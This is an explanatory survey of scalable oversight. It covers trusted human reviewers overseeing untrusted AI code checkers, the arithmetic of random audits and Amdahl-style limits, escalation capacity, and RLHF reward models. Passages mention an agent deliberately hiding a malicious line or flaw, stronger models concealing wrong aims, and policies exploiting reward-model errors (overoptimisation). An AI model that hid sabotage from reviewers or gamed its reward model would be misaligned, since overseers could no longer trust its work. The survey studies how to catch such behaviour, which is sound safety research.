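# Scalable oversight that combines trusted and untrusted components

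## The problem and the parts of an oversight system

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that seeks ways to judge AI outputs accurately when they are too numerous or too hard for people to check unaided. These outputs may be answers, plans, proofs or computer programs. Developers need such judgements to steer what a model learns during training and to decide which outputs people act on once the model is in use. Most schemes combine scarce, reliable parts, such as human experts, with plentiful ones that may be wrong or even mislead.

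The example used throughout is an AI agent that has written a few hundred lines of code to add a feature to a company's software. Before the change goes live, ten AI checkers and one human engineer examine it. A checker is any component, human or machine, that examines an output and returns a verdict, a score or a criticism. Companies already work this way. Anthropic's announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product in which a team of AI agents searches each proposed change for bugs in parallel, tests the suspected bugs to weed out false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

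### Too many outputs, and outputs too hard

If the engineer needs an hour to read a change properly and the agent submits forty a day, each change gets twelve minutes of an eight-hour day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this strain on reviewers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Reversals and later repairs stayed flat, so the study shows that reviewers paid less attention to each change, but not that the software got worse.

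An output can also be too difficult for people to evaluate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical superhuman assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and a few more hours of an engineer's time would hardly change that.

Definitions of scalable oversight have tended to focus either on the resources supervision takes or on the abilities of the systems being supervised. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a designer who can find out whether behaviour is good, for instance by asking a person, but for whom asking often is impractical. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that must throw out stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and can only occasionally ask whether anyone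 has lost something. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that cost is the more central difficulty. In his typical case, a person could eventually understand any one of a model's actions, but only through a long investigation that is too expensive to repeat for every action. The developer therefore has to set an oversight budget per action, which limits how subtle a fault the review can find. Shlegeris grants that the distinction between a quantitative and a qualitative problem disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since some would exhaust the budget of the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come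 from early transformative models, which could change the world without being much smarter than people. The entire project would probably catch a dangerous action by such a model if it scrutinized that action, but a twelve-minute review might well miss it.

The discussion below the post again uses the example of a code change. To "understand" the change in this sense, a reviewer has to be able to say how good it is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole, but she doesn't need to know the best way to write it.

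On this view, an oversight method succeeds if it produces better verdicts per hour of expert time. Developers can then choose how much expert time to spend on each verdict. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model being trained to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. An expert would have to read all the pages to produce one training label. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best to collect a small number of labels that each take this much work, instead of the many quick ones they collect now.

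*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that a model may act on statistical correlations in a large dataset, or on learned concepts that have no short description in words. Even an expert with unlimited patience would then have no explanation to follow. This matters because a patient expert's slow verdicts can serve as a standard for measuring cheaper checkers only if she would eventually reach the right ones. Burns and colleagues address the case where that standard is missing by studying how a strong model might generalise correctly from flawed supervision, whereas most of the field tries to improve the supervision itself.

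For everyday code review, the shortage of reviewers' time looks like the more immediate problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds what experts can understand. Their forecast covers most of the work but allows for exceptions. The Google DeepMind paper notes that experts already have trouble with AI outputs on some hard science questions.

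### What it means to trust a component

A trusted component is a person, model or program whose verdict the system relies on without checking it further. The system uses an untrusted component's output only after something else has checked or corrected it. The engineer is trusted because her approval puts the change live, while the ten AI checkers are untrusted because a warning from one of them leads only to a closer look.

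Calling a component "trusted" describes its role and doesn't imply that it is reliable. Ross Anderson's *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* cites the US Department of Defense's usage, in which a trusted component is "one which can break the security policy". In this sense, a patient trusts a doctor with medical records because the doctor is able to leak them. Trusted components can therefore be wrong, and no later check catches their errors. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, warns that compulsory human review can create false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking.

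The most direct way for designers to justify relying on a component is to test it on items whose correct verdicts are known and count its mistakes. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson treats assurance as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way, and lists failure statistics as evidence for it, along with the people and process behind the system. An estimate based on test results holds for items like those tested, so an engineer who finds nineteen of twenty accidental bugs may do far worse against an agent that hides a flaw on purpose.

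Knowing a component's incentives can support trust in it when few measurements are available. The engineer has a reason to review changes carefully because she will have to answer for an outage. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question AI researchers about work that AI helped to produce, and they expect the prospect of an audit to make the researchers understand that work better. Debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, tries to create a similar incentive for machines by rewarding each side for exposing the other's errors. But incentives are easy to misread, because an engineer with forty changes in her queue also has a reason to approve them quickly.

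The remaining reason to trust a component is that it is simple enough for people to inspect. Kaspersky's *Trusted vs trustworthy components* gives the example of a web server that has to verify users' identities. The server is far too large to vet, so the designer moves the identity check into a small separate service, vets that and leaves the server untrusted. People can trust a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, for the same reason. Inspecting the checker establishes what it does, but not whether someone gave it the right statement to verify.

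All of these grounds tend to favour components less capable than the best available. Simplicity favours small programs. A long record of measured accuracy favours models that have been in use for a while, and personal accountability favours people, who are slow. The newest and strongest model has the shortest record and is too large to inspect. If its aims are wrong, its abilities also make it better at hiding them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early Anthropic paper on training with AI feedback, says that an AI supervisor must keep pace with the capability of the system it supervises and must stay aligned with its developers' goals. Meeting one of these conditions does not help meet the other. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an imperfectly aligned overseer may have hidden biases or be exploited by a more powerful model.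 Usually, therefore, a weaker trusted component judges the work of stronger untrusted ones. Guan and colleagues note that cryptographers have studied this arrangement for decades, calling the trusted part the "verifier" and the untrusted part the "prover".

### Four places for the trusted part

The engineer can do her work before the agent writes anything. She judges a few thousand earlier changes, and each verdict becomes a trusted label, which designers treat as the truth when they train or measure other checkers. Such labels can train a reward model, which learns from human or AI preferences and scores another model's outputs during training. They can also correct an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. The stated aim of *Constitutional AI* was to use less but better human supervision, and it largely replaced direct human judgements of harmfulness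 with AI feedback. When the engineer only supplies training labels, her work does not grow with every new output, but later verdicts inherit any errors or gaps in her labels.

She can instead audit a sample. The AI checkers decide on all changes, and she re-examines a few that chance selects. If a fraction $f$ of all changes is bad and she audits $n$ of them independently at random, she finds at least one bad change with probability

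$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Bodkin and colleagues use this arithmetic for their audits of researchers' understanding. At a failure rate of 5%, 45 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits give 99%. At a failure rate of 25%, nine and 17 audits are enough to reach the same chances. The total number of changes does not appear in the formula, so a million changes need no more audits than a thousand. But this many audits can reliably detect only widespread failure. If one change in ten thousand contains sabotage, 45 random audits have less than a half percent chance of finding it.

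When the engineer comes last, she makes the final decision based on the checkers' findings. Her work grows with the number of items, unless the checkers pass on only some of them. The escalation rate is the fraction of items that untrusted checkers pass on to a trusted reviewer. A low rate saves her time, but if she never looks at changes that drew no warning, the system relies on the checkers' judgment without a further check, which makes them the trusted part for those changes.

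Finally, she can use nested oversight, in which each overseen system, once accepted, oversees a stronger one. She examines one modest AI checker until she is willing to rely on it, that checker helps vet a stronger one, and so on. The engineer examines only the first checker herself, so she has no direct knowledge of what the later ones are doing.

### Testing a method when the truth is hidden

Oversight methods are meant for questions that people cannot settle unaided, so it is hard to test whether a method works. Experimenters can address this by using questions whose answers they know and withholding those answers. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an approach she called sandwiching. It uses a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the aim is to help the less able group reproduce the more able group's judgements.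 In one of her examples, expert engineers first train a coding model with their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot program then try to reach the same performance by some other process.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design involving experts, a model and non-experts. The experts can judge the task well. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not use it reliably. The non-experts mean well but lack some crucial skill, and they may not use any help from the experts, including existing written material. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task properly. The experts then grade the outcome, and the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to grade the outcome.

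A cheaper version uses questions with known answers instead of experts. It needs only a weak judge, either a person or a small model, and experimenters who know the answers but don't tell the judge. For the code change, the experimenters could plant a security hole, give the change and the ten AI checkers to someone who doesn't know the programming language, and see whether that person finds the hole.

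It is an open question whether methods that succeed in these domains will also succeed where no expert exists. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes this as a hope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains why the gap between a human judge and a future AI is hard to imitate. Experimenters can hide information from the judge, but this doesn't weaken her reasoning, and a future AI may also be better than her at reasoning and persuasion. They can instead use a small model as the judge, but it may be too weak to follow the arguments.

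### Speed and accuracy

Ten checkers can divide the work or all do the same work. Dividing it makes checking faster, and Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of speed. Throughput is the number of verdicts a fixed budget yields, and it rises when each checker reviews a tenth of the day's changes. Latency is the delay before a verdict arrives, and it falls when the checkers split a single change among them. Latency matters when agents have to wait for a review, or when training a model requires quick feedback.

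The trusted share, the fraction of the work on one item that only a trusted component may do, limits both gains. If the engineer must spend twelve minutes on each change herself, a hundred more checkers will not shorten that time. Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives the limit that such an indivisible step puts on the total gain.

Repetition is meant to improve accuracy. All ten checkers read the whole change, and the system combines their verdicts. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers fail on different changes. Shared errors are mistakes that several checkers make on the same items, and they make the checkers' agreement weak evidence. If ten copies of one model all overlook the same security hole, their ten approvals are no stronger evidence than one. Designers can vary the checkers. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, describes specialised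 agents that look for logic errors, security holes and other faults. Agents built on the same underlying model may still miss the same faults.

Easing one limit can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. A second engineer doubles the trusted hours but does nothing about a flaw that every checker misses. More varied checkers may catch that flaw, but if any one of them can raise an alarm, their false alarms add up, and each one that reaches the engineer takes some of her twelve minutes.

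## How far a trusted step limits the gain from more checkers

Amdahl's law began as an argument against building computers out of many processors. Amdahl (1967) was answering people who believed that single processors had reached their limits. He noted that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the amount of housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its current level. Housekeeping would then take between a seventh and a fifth of the original running time, which limits the overall speedup to five to seven times, however fast the rest of the machine is. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly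 as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula now named after him is easiest to derive from an example. The code change can serve as that example, with the engineer in place of the sequential housekeeping and the AI checkers in place of the parallel processors. This is an analogy, since Amdahl and the computer scientists who later revised his argument wrote about computers, and none of them discussed the oversight of AI.

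Suppose that one person working alone would need two hours to review the change fully, including the time to run tests and trace its effects on the rest of the program. Twelve of those minutes go on the final judgement, which only the engineer may make. The trusted share $s$ is therefore 12/120, or 0.1. The checkers can divide the other 108 minutes among themselves, and the engineer decides when they have finished. If $N$ checkers each work as fast as the lone reviewer and split the work evenly, the review takes $12 + 108/N$ minutes. In general, a job that took one unit of time now takes $s + (1-s)/N$, and the gain in speed is

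$$S(N)=\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}.$$

Ten checkers shorten the review to 22.8 minutes, a gain of 5.3 times, and a hundred shorten it to about 13 minutes, a gain of 9.2 times. Going from ten checkers to a hundred saves almost ten minutes, but adding another nine hundred saves less than one minute. The review takes at least the engineer's twelve minutes, so the gain stays below 10 times however many checkers are added.

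If the company instead halves the engineer's step, a review with a hundred checkers takes 7.1 minutes. The gain is then about 16.9, which no number of extra checkers could reach while her step took twelve minutes. Halving the trusted step saves $s/2$ of the original time, and doubling the number of checkers saves $(1-s)/(2N)$. These savings are equal when $N=(1-s)/s$, which is nine in the example. Doubling the checkers saves more time until the company has nine of them, after which halving the engineer's step saves more.

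The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up the writing and leaves the checking alone. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives a hypothetical project where writing the design takes 20% of the time. An AI that writes twenty times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and one that writes instantly would make it 1.25 times as fast. That ceiling rises if AI also speeds up debugging or verification. The paper adds that teams can save time by overlapping the stages, even if the total work stays the same. Likewise, the engineer could read the change while the checkers are still testing it. Only the part of her judgement that depends on their findings has to wait, so only that part counts towards $s$ when measuring how long the review takes.

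Splitting up a review and merging the findings also takes work, which the basic formula leaves out. To account for this, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, multiply $N$ by an efficiency between 0 and 1. At an efficiency of 0.5, ten checkers do the work of five, and the gain in the example drops from 5.3 to 3.6. They present this as a rough heuristic that still needs testing. They estimate a gain of about 1.6 for recent coding agents, based on rough estimates of how much work the agents can share and how efficiently they share it.

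A constant efficiency leaves the ceiling at 10, since enough extra checkers make up for the waste. The limit is tighter if the engineer does the merging. If she needs 18 seconds to read each checker's report, the review takes $12 + 108/N + 0.3N$ minutes. This is shortest with 19 checkers, at about 23 minutes, and rises to 43 minutes with a hundred.

### When to spend on the trusted part

Halving the engineer's step would cost money that could have bought more checkers. Chip designers face a similar choice between one strong processor and many weak ones. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, gave the designer a fixed budget of $n$ units, each enough for one basic processor. The designer can combine $r$ of the units into a single strong processor, whose speed is $\mathrm{perf}(r)$ times that of a basic one. The strong processor does the sequential work alone and then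 helps with the parallel work. With $s$ again as the sequential share, the gain over a single basic processor is

$$S=\frac{1}{\frac{s}{\mathrm{perf}(r)}+\frac{1-s}{\mathrm{perf}(r)+n-r}}.$$

Hill and Marty set $\mathrm{perf}(r)=\sqrt{r}$ for their graphs, so a processor three times as fast uses nine times as many units. Building one can still be worthwhile, because all the other processors are idle during the sequential work. With 1,024 units and a program that is 99% parallel, basic processors alone give a gain of at most 91. Replacing some of them with one strong processor raises the limit to 531.

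Carried over to code review by analogy, the formula shows how a company might divide 100 units between the engineer and the checkers when $s=0.1$:

| Units spent on the engineer | Her speed | Checkers left | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 91 | 23.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 75 | 32.0 |
| 36 | 6 | 64 | 33.9 |
| 64 | 8 | 36 | 30.3 |

The best split gives the engineer about 40 of the 100 units. Beyond that point, having fewer checkers adds more time than her extra speed saves. Giving her units also doesn't help when the budget and the trusted share are both small. With ten units and a trusted share of $s=0.01$, using only basic checkers gives a gain of 9.2, and moving four units to the engineer lowers it to 7.8.

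The square root is an assumption about chips, so a company would have to measure how much its own reviewers speed up when given better tools or assistants who prepare the evidence. A more serious weakness of the analogy is that a processor running twice as fast still gives the same answer, whereas an engineer who decides in six minutes may miss a flaw she would have found in twelve. None of these formulas covers accuracy, and adding checkers may not improve it if they make the same errors.

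### Delay and throughput

Amdahl's law describes how long one change waits for its verdict when a trusted step has to come last. The engineer also has a queue of other changes, and the order of the steps makes no difference to how many of them she can finish in a day. That number depends on the supply of trusted time and on how much of it each item uses:

$$\text{throughput}\le\frac{\text{trusted hours available}}{\text{trusted hours per item}}.$$

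An engineer who spends twelve minutes on each change can review 40 in an eight-hour day. This limit is simple arithmetic, so it holds for people as well as machines. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on modelling computer systems, derives the general version. If every job needs $D_{max}$ seconds at the busiest station, the system cannot finish more than $1/D_{max}$ jobs per second, and a backlog grows without limit once jobs arrive faster than that. An engineer who receives 50 changes a day falls ten further behind each day. After four working weeks, a new change waits behind 200 others, which is five days' work, although the review itself would take about 13 minutes.

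For a single engineer, the capacity bound allows the same maximum gain as Amdahl's law. An engineer who did all 120 minutes of each review alone would finish four changes a day. With unlimited checkers, the engineer finishes 40, and this tenfold gain is again $1/s$. The two limits differ once the company hires a second engineer. The daily maximum rises to 80, but the shortest possible review time stays the same because each change still needs twelve minutes of one engineer's time.

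A change can even make a system faster for a single job but slower under heavy load. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that was choosing interim computers for its twenty sites. One candidate, the IBM 8130, was expected to perform 1.5 to 2 times as well as the existing machines. Its faster disk cut disk time per request from 4.0 to 1.9 seconds, but its slightly slower processor raised processor time from 4.6 to 5.1 seconds. A request running alone would finish in 7.0 seconds instead of 8.6. Under heavy load, however, the processor limited throughput, and the maximum fell by about a tenth. Further tests confirmed that the new machine would do worse with roughly fifteen or more terminals in use.

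An AI review tool could have the same effect. If it halves the checkers' time but writes longer reports that take the engineer an extra minute per change, an isolated change may get its verdict sooner, but her daily limit drops from 40 changes to 36.

To raise the limit without hiring, the company has to reduce the time she spends on each change or send her fewer changes. If the checkers escalate only one change in ten, the average trusted time per change falls to 1.2 minutes, and the limit rises to 400 changes a day. The actual gain may be smaller, because something else, such as the machines that run the tests, can become the bottleneck. The quality of the result also depends on what the checkers let through, and assessing that requires field data on AI screening.

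The bound holds only while the engineer spends twelve minutes on each change, and a study by He and colleagues found that reviewers under pressure pay less attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this fatigue in a model of an AI guard that escalates a coding agent's risky actions to a person for approval. A guard that escalates five hundred actions a day can leave the system less safe than one that escalates five, so the safest escalation rate in the model is below the maximum. This finding comes from modelling on scored data and still needs to be tested with human reviewers.

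The capacity bound limits how much work a company can verify, but a company can also skip the review and may then deploy much more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a shortage of human verification will not stop deployment. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper, while scarce expertise and slow feedback make verification more expensive. For some tasks, verification may cost more than it is worth even where it is technically possible, which gives companies a reason to deploy the work unchecked.

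### When the checked work grows

Amdahl's formula assumes the job stays the same size as workers are added. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that this is rarely true outside academic research. People with a larger machine run a larger problem, for instance with a finer grid or more time steps, in about the same time. His group at Sandia National Laboratories simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow on 1,024 processors. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives gains of roughly 110 to 200. The group reported gains of 1,016 to 1,021, relative to the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem.

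If $s'$ is the fraction of the parallel machine's running time that goes on serial work, the scaled gain is

$$S'(N)=s'+(1-s')N=N+(1-N)s'.$$

For $s'=0.1$, this is 9.1 with ten processors and 90.1 with a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit as processors are added. In the code review, the engineer would still take twelve minutes, but each of a hundred checkers would now work for 108 minutes. Together they would do 10,812 minutes of work in two hours, which is 90.1 times what one person could do in that time.

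The two formulas give the same gain when applied to the same review. When a hundred checkers finish the original job in 13 minutes, the engineer's twelve minutes make up about 92% of the elapsed time. Putting that value of $s'$ into Gustafson's formula gives a gain of 9.2, as before. Gustafson and Amdahl disagree on a factual question, whether the serial part grows with the problem. In the Sandia programs, loading the program and moving data in and out took about the same time whatever the size of the simulation. Sun and Chen (2010) also had growing workloads in mind when they took a more optimistic view than Hill and Marty of chips with many processors.

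Whether this optimism carries over to oversight depends on what the checkers do with their 10,800 minutes. If they run many more tests on the same few hundred lines, the engineer might need no longer than before to decide, and the company would get a more thorough review in the same two hours. But if the agent has written a change a hundred times as long, and the engineer has to read the same proportion of it, her twelve minutes become 1,200, her share of the total work returns to 10%, and Amdahl's ceiling applies again.

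### Does human effort grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that for most work with AI agents, human effort does grow in proportion to the task. Liang applies Amdahl's law to AI directly, although the main concern is productivity and checking is only part of it. In the model a task consists of $E$ small decisions. A fraction $\nu$ of them are novel, which means that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort $H$ is the sum of four terms:

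$$H=H_{spec}+H_{verify}+H_{correct}+H_{decompose}.$$

Specification is the work of telling the agent what to do about the novel decisions, so it costs about $\nu E$. Verification costs at least $c_vE$, because Liang assumes that a person has to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output. The correction term rests on the idea that small errors carry the agent away from its intended path in a random walk. To keep it within a given tolerance, someone has to step in at regular intervals, and the number of interventions is proportional to $E$. Decomposition, the work of dividing the task into pieces that the agent can handle, gets a constant cost per decision without a separate derivation. The total is

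$$H=(\nu+c_v+c_c+c_d)E.$$

A more reliable agent needs fewer checks, but the number of checks still grows in proportion to the length of the task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a person who wants at least an 80% chance that the work between checks is free of errors has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9%, the interval is 223 steps. A task of ten thousand steps therefore needs about 450 checks from the person at 99% and 45 at 99.9%.

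Liang lists the assumptions behind this result and considers what would follow if each of them failed:

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions; effort falls, but stays close to proportional |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant | Agents get some decisions partly right; effort stays proportional |
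| Verification requires inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs could make the cost of checking constant |
| People know what they want and tell the agent | If they find out only as they see results, effort is at least proportional; agents with goals of their own fall outside the model |
| The agent does not learn during the task | Specification effort could grow only with the logarithm of task size |

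Liang considers learning during the task the most likely way for the model to fail.

These assumptions build the proportionality into the model, and Liang calls adding the four terms "essentially bookkeeping". The paper also makes a bolder claim, that human effort is either proportional to task size or constant, with nothing in between. This follows only because the model's constants do not change with task size. If long tasks were repetitive enough that the novel fraction fell as $1/\sqrt{E}$, for example, specification effort would grow as $\sqrt{E}$. Liang acknowledges that the claim of only two possibilities is the one most likely to be wrong.

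The paper's simulations cannot settle the matter, because they restate the assumptions. The program charges one unit of effort for each novel decision, a fixed amount for inspecting every decision and two units for each error that the agent fails to correct. In one setting 30% of decisions are novel, inspection costs 0.05 per decision, and the agent fails on 70% of novel decisions and 5% of routine ones. Simple arithmetic gives an expected effort of

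$$0.3+0.05+2(0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.05)=0.84$$

per decision, whatever the length of the task. Liang's simulation of 5,000 decisions gives 0.841. The paper says that the simulations do not "prove" the model, yet it later describes their results as confirming its prediction.

Liang also cites field studies that seem to fit, including a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, which Liang attributes to the novelty of the tasks. But Liang gives this explanation after the fact, without an independent measure of novelty. Comparing work with and without AI also cannot show how effort changes with task size.

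More people can shorten the calendar time of a large task, although coordinating them takes work too. Liang gives the time for a team of $n$ as

$$T(n)=\frac{cE}{n}+\beta n+\gamma\tau n,$$

where $c$ is the human effort per decision, $\beta$ the cost of keeping people's intentions consistent, $\gamma$ the cost of integrating their work and $\tau$ the speed at which each person's agents produce it. The time is shortest when

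$$n=\sqrt{\frac{cE}{\beta+\gamma\tau}}.$$

In Liang's example of 5,000 decisions, the best team without AI has 100 people and needs 100 units of time. If agents cut the effort per decision to a tenth, the best team shrinks to about 18 people, but the job still takes 55 units because each person produces more for the others to integrate. At the best team size, calendar time grows with $\sqrt{E}$, while total human effort grows with $E$. A company could therefore meet a deadline by hiring more reviewers, but the cost of review would still rise in proportion to the output.

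If verification requires inspecting a fixed fraction of the output, trusted work grows in proportion to the output, and Gustafson's reply to Amdahl doesn't help overseers. The fixed-fraction assumption clearly holds in some cases. Suppose an agent has hidden one malicious line among $E$ lines of code, and the engineer checking it doesn't know where to look. If she reads $k$ lines at random, she finds the malicious line with probability $k/E$. To have a 90% chance of finding it, she has to read 90% of the code, however long it is.

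The assumption fails when faults are common and the aim is only to find out that they exist. The number of checks needed then does not depend on the number of items, as with the random audits of Bodkin and colleagues. Liang asserts, without a derivation, that even learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to the task. Such audits are a counterexample when faults are common.

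Checking a result can also be much quicker than reading the work that led to it. Liang's example is an instruction to build an app that brings in $100,000 a year on a budget of $10,000. Checking the income takes the owner the same time however long the code is. But the owner may discover that the app is legally dubious or serves a market the company cannot support, and each objection adds to the specification. The engineer also could not detect a hidden security hole from the income figure.

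The engineer can avoid reading most of the code only if something that has already examined it helps her find the malicious line. If an untrusted checker has the ability and incentive to point to the line, she can judge that line alone. Some forms of debate rely on this to keep the judge's work almost constant as the disputed argument grows. A proof checker can instead check every step at machine speed, and a reward model can score new outputs without further human judgements.

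## Reward models trained on a small set of human judgements

Training a language model by trial and error takes hundreds of thousands of judgements of its outputs, more than people can give for every model they train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model that predicts them, and use the reward model's scores for the rest of the training. In the code example, the agent would practise on new tasks, and a reward model trained on the engineer's past judgements would score each attempt while she did other work.

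### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI used this method in 2022 to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model trained in this step the policy.

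A ranking shows which of two answers is better but gives neither of them a score. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the difference between two scores as a measure of how likely people are to prefer one answer. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

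Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

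where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred. A pair adds 0.31 to the average if the preferred answer leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the contractors' own answers an average score of 0.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They got better results by treating all the pairs from a ranking as one example.

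During the last step, the policy earns the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

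### One set of labels, many scores

The training set for InstructGPT's reward model contained rankings for 33,207 prompts. Each run of reinforcement learning used 256,000 of the model's scores, almost eight per ranking. A single run still saved little human reading, because contractors had read several answers for each ranking, between 133,000 and 299,000 in all. Ouyang and colleagues saved more by training policies of three sizes against the same reward model, which took at least 768,000 scores and no further rankings.

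If people spend $H$ hours on labels and the reward model scores $N$ outputs, the trusted time per output is $H/N$, which falls towards zero as $N$ grows. An engineer who judges 3,000 code changes at twelve minutes each works for 600 hours, or about two seconds per output if the model scores a million. The model scores new outputs without her, so the trusted share of the work on each one is zero and Amdahl's law does not limit the speedup. Her labelling time stays the same however many outputs the model scores, just as the time Gustafson's group spent loading a program stayed the same whatever the size of the simulation.

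The accuracy of the scores now limits the system. Nobody checks each score during training, so the reward model itself has become a trusted component. Reward models can be accurate by ordinary measures. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

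Those figures apply to answers like the ones people had ranked. Reinforcement learning then searches for answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers this search will reach, and that a good fit to the existing labels doesn't guarantee this.

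### How true reward rises and then falls

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's scores keep improving but the quality of its answers stops improving or gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops. Doing this with people would have taken too many labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

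They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy as it is, draws $n$ answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the highest-scoring was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score had risen to 0.90 and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the gold score for this one was positive again. The averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold reward was close to

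$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gain, and $\beta$ controls the losses that build up with distance. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ as round numbers for illustration. The peak is then at $d=2$, with a gain of one standard deviation in gold reward. For best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives the number of answers needed to reach each distance:

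| Answers sampled | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is therefore no better than choosing from six. The reinforcement-learning curve also has a peak, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

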